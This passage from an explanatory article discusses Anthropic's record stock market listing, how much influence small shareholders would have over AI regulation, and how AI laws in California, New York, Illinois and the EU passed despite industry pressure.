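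Anthropic's offering went ahead on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The company set aside up to a fifth of the shares for ordinary investors (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). But the offering covered only about 5 per cent of the company, so those investors got at most about 1 per cent of it. Their share will probably grow as employees and early backers sell and as index funds buy.

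Many households' savings already depended on AI companies. AI stocks had produced nearly three-quarters of the year's gains in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026). Another AI company's stock market listing adds to that existing exposure.

Small shareholders are also unlikely to organise on their own, for the reasons Olson gave. Suppose a household has $100,000 in shares, 2 per cent of it in Anthropic, and a law halves the company's value. The household would lose $1,000, which is hardly worth a campaign. But the company could campaign in the name of its small shareholders, and legislators could see the share price fall on the day a committee approved a bill. Someone with a broad index fund also owns shares in banks and hospitals that AI agents might attack, so a safety law could protect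 part of their savings.

Shareholders won't have much direct control over Anthropic either. The founders hold a special class of share that will let them largely run the company, thezvi concludes. Amodei promised on the day of the listing that Anthropic would "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Nobody can test that promise until safety and profit conflict.

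The article's point about contracts is stronger. Anthropic must pay for most of its computing capacity whether it uses it or not, which makes any long pause expensive. Those commitments would have existed without the listing, but to list, the company had to publish a prospectus describing them, so Congress now knows more about what a pause would cost.

### Laws that passed anyway

The following laws all restrict private companies that use or develop AI.

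| Law | Proposed | Signed | Time | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | About nine months | Large frontier developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents |
| New York, RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | About nine months | Similar to California's, with faster incident reports |
| Illinois, HB 3773 | February 2023 | August 2024 | About 18 months | Employers may not use AI that discriminates, and must tell workers when they use it |
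| EU AI Act | April 2021 | June 2024 | About 38 months | Bans on some uses, rules for high-risk uses, and duties for developers of general-purpose models |

California and New York passed their AI laws nearly as fast as Congress passed the McMahon bill, which took a little over seven months. But California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in September 2024 after much of the industry opposed it. Counting from that bill's introduction, the state took about 20 months, and the law it passed was weaker. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, dropped the liability provisions from the second and concentrated on disclosure.

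New York's law also became milder after the legislature passed it. The original version set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that cut the maximums to $1 million and $3 million and brought the text closer to California's. So companies influenced both laws but did not stop them.

California's maximum fine is also $1 million per violation. Anthropic takes in that much in about six and a half minutes at its October revenue rate of $81 billion a year. A large developer would probably worry more about bad publicity or a lawsuit than about the fine.

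The Illinois law applies to many more businesses, since employers in every industry use software to choose staff. But it regulates how they use AI and doesn't restrict which models developers can train.

The EU went furthest. It requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. The European Commission can fine them up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order them to restrict or withdraw a model. For Anthropic, 3 per cent would be about $2.4 billion at its October revenue rate.

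Private interests shaped this law too. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of general-purpose models follow codes of conduct, at first without penalties. France and Germany each had a promising developer, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, that strict rules might hold back. The final Act kept binding rules but reserved the heaviest for the most powerful models. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying many of the rules for high-risk uses, which were due to apply in August 2026.

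None of these laws transfers a model, a data centre or a patent to the government. They cost legislatures little money and leave the companies in business, which is probably much of the reason they passed. Their supporters also faced fewer obstacles than they would have in Washington, because California's legislature has no filibuster and no single president can veto an EU law.
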